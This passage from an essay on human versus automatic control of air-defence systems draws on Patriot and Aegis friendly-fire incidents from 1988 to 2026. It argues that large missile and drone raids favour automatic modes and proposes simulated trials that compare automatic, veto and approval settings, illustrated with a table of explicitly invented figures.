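Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy taught their crews to treat them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves the crew very little time. Patriot had also seemed a great success in the 1991 Gulf War, and its crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

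Their training made it harder to do anything else. Investigators criticised the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment. For 12 years it had trained the officers in charge of firing to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some had lost the skills to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley says that after 1991 the Army also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

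The Navy favoured human judgment. Several sailors take part in identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it for them, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. But the same manual told crews that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this rule can be rightly sceptical of its equipment and still shoot down an airliner, because scepticism protects people only if it leads the crew to hold fire.

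Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine, training and staffing can bias it towards the system or towards people, and that neither bias removes the risk. They recommend that armed forces regularly review their policies as the technology changes. This is sensible, but three shootdowns can't show which service had the safer approach. Patriot mainly faced ballistic missiles in 2003, while the Vincennes faced boats and aircraft at close range. A fair comparison would also need to count the mistakes each approach prevented, which rarely lead to an inquiry.

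After 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, but this proved difficult to put into practice. In a 2006 trial of new software and a larger command post, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard, so the trial is weak evidence of what well-trained crews could have done. But it suggests that giving operators more authority won't achieve much by itself.

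Hawley traces part of the problem to an assumption by Patriot's developers. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, and the developers assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the difficulty as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

### Three recent failures

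On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry, published a year later, found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training, poor communication and failed equipment. Most of the fault therefore seems to lie with people, including those who sent the crew to sea badly prepared. Equipment failures contributed, but it is less clear whether software chose the wrong target.

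In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. One pilot who ejected was shot down again about a month later, by an enemy missile over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). As far as public records show, no investigator has explained whether software misclassified the jets, IFF failed, or somebody ignored a correct identification, so the case does not yet support either side of the argument about automation.

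The opposite error, letting an attacker through, occurred on 1 March, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's inquiry, released in heavily redacted form, found that neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone and that no alarm sounded, according to KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026). Soldiers had just left their bunkers after an all-clear. Some heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the drone hit.

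The choice between human and automatic firing made no difference there, because neither a system nor an officer can respond to something that hasn't been detected. The public findings don't establish whether detection failed because the radar was unsuitable, badly placed or overwhelmed. Planners had also moved troops to the port because intelligence suggested that Iran was unlikely to attack it. That judgment turned out badly, but the inquiry blamed nobody.

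### Why salvos favour automatic modes

According to the Army inquiry, Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones in that war, and the defenders intercepted most of them. Attacks on this scale make it much harder for an officer to consider each shot.

Ballistic missiles leave a crew little time to check each target, while drones are slower but can arrive in numbers too large to check. A missile travelling at 1,500 metres a second and first tracked 60 kilometres away would hit in 40 seconds. The crew would have less time than that to decide, because its own missile needs time to reach the target. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and first seen at 20 kilometres would take 400 seconds to arrive, which is plenty of time to check one drone. But if each check takes ten seconds, a single crew can check at most four of these missiles or 40 of these drones before they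 arrive. In a raid of 100 drones, at least 60 would go unchecked.

Those 60 keep flying in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system can fire at all of them, along with any friendly aircraft that meets the same conditions. Adding crews helps, but the crews must avoid firing at the same targets, and an enemy can usually add drones faster than an army can train officers.

Hawley is not enthusiastic about automation but accepts that large missile attacks require it. Operators who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and Hawley regards this excessive distrust as the opposite of the blind trust that contributed to the 2003 shootdowns. The Air Force was so cautious after the F/A-18 was lost that it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even to defend themselves, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask. Patriot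 fired no more missiles in that war, and luckily Iraq fired none that Patriot needed to stop.

Officers can still exercise judgment before a raid by deciding where and when the automatic mode applies. They might allow it for steep, very fast tracks that no aircraft could produce, require approval for anything slower, and keep friendly aircraft out of one sector. US Directive 3000.09 permits this because it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Such rules would probably have helped the Tornado, because its battery's criteria were too broad. They wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like the kind of missile the automatic mode was meant for.

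A busy sky also makes friendly fire more likely. In 2003, Patriot batteries faced nine missiles over a month. The Defense Science Board expected later wars to be harder, with batteries facing missiles and aircraft at the same time. In such a war, crews have the strongest reason to switch to automatic mode when it endangers the most friendly pilots.

### Trials on the same raids

The armed forces could find out how much a veto is worth by running the same simulated raids in three modes. The system would fire on its own in the first, a crew could stop its shots in the second, and a crew would have to approve each shot in the third. The armed forces would then count the friendly aircraft shot down and the attackers let through in each mode. Real incidents can't provide this comparison because nobody can replay them in a different mode.

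The results would probably depend on how much time crews had. Suppose a trial showed crews a few hundred of the software's mistaken shots and a few hundred correct ones, and produced the rates in the second and third columns below. The last two columns apply those rates to the 2003 war, in which Patriot fired correctly at nine missiles and mistakenly at two friendly aircraft.

| Time to decide | Mistaken shots stopped | Correct shots stopped | Friendly aircraft saved | Missiles let through |
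|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 2% | 1.6 | 0.18 |

With these invented figures, a ten-second veto lets through more missiles than the number of friendly aircraft it saves. At 30 seconds, the veto is worth having unless a missile that gets through does more than about twice as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. At 60 seconds, that threshold rises to about nine times as much harm. With real figures, a commander could judge when to rely on the crew and when the veto has become a formality. Those figures might differ between a drone raid and a missile attack, even with the same number of seconds for each target.

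The raids would have to contain the conditions that caused past errors, such as dead transponders, late airliners, false tracks and lost communications. In 1988, Fogarty suggested that some of the target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated enemies. Simulators can do this on a larger scale. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

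The software's errors are rare, so measuring them takes many simulated flights. To be fairly confident that it shoots at fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a mistaken shot. The software can work through that many without a crew, but people can't, so the testers would have to collect the cases the software gets wrong and show those to crews. Crews would soon expect these cases if they came one after another, so some should arrive late in a long, quiet shift, when a real operator would be bored.

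The crews would also need proper training first, which the crews in the 2006 trial lacked. The West Point experiment can't replace such a trial, because its cadets had little practice and weren't facing a raid.

Testers should vary the information available as well as the mode. If a crew linked to a second radar stops many more mistaken shots than an isolated crew, the next run should give the software the same radar data. If the software then does as well as the crew, the battery needed a better connection more than it needed a human veto. If the crew still does better, perhaps because it knows which friendly jets are due home, that would be direct evidence of what human judgment adds.

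The best time for such trials is before an army buys the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot's all-or-none switch, for example, was already part of the design when Hawley warned the Army about relying on the system's automatic mode in 1992, eight years after the first batteries entered service and 11 years before the shootdowns.
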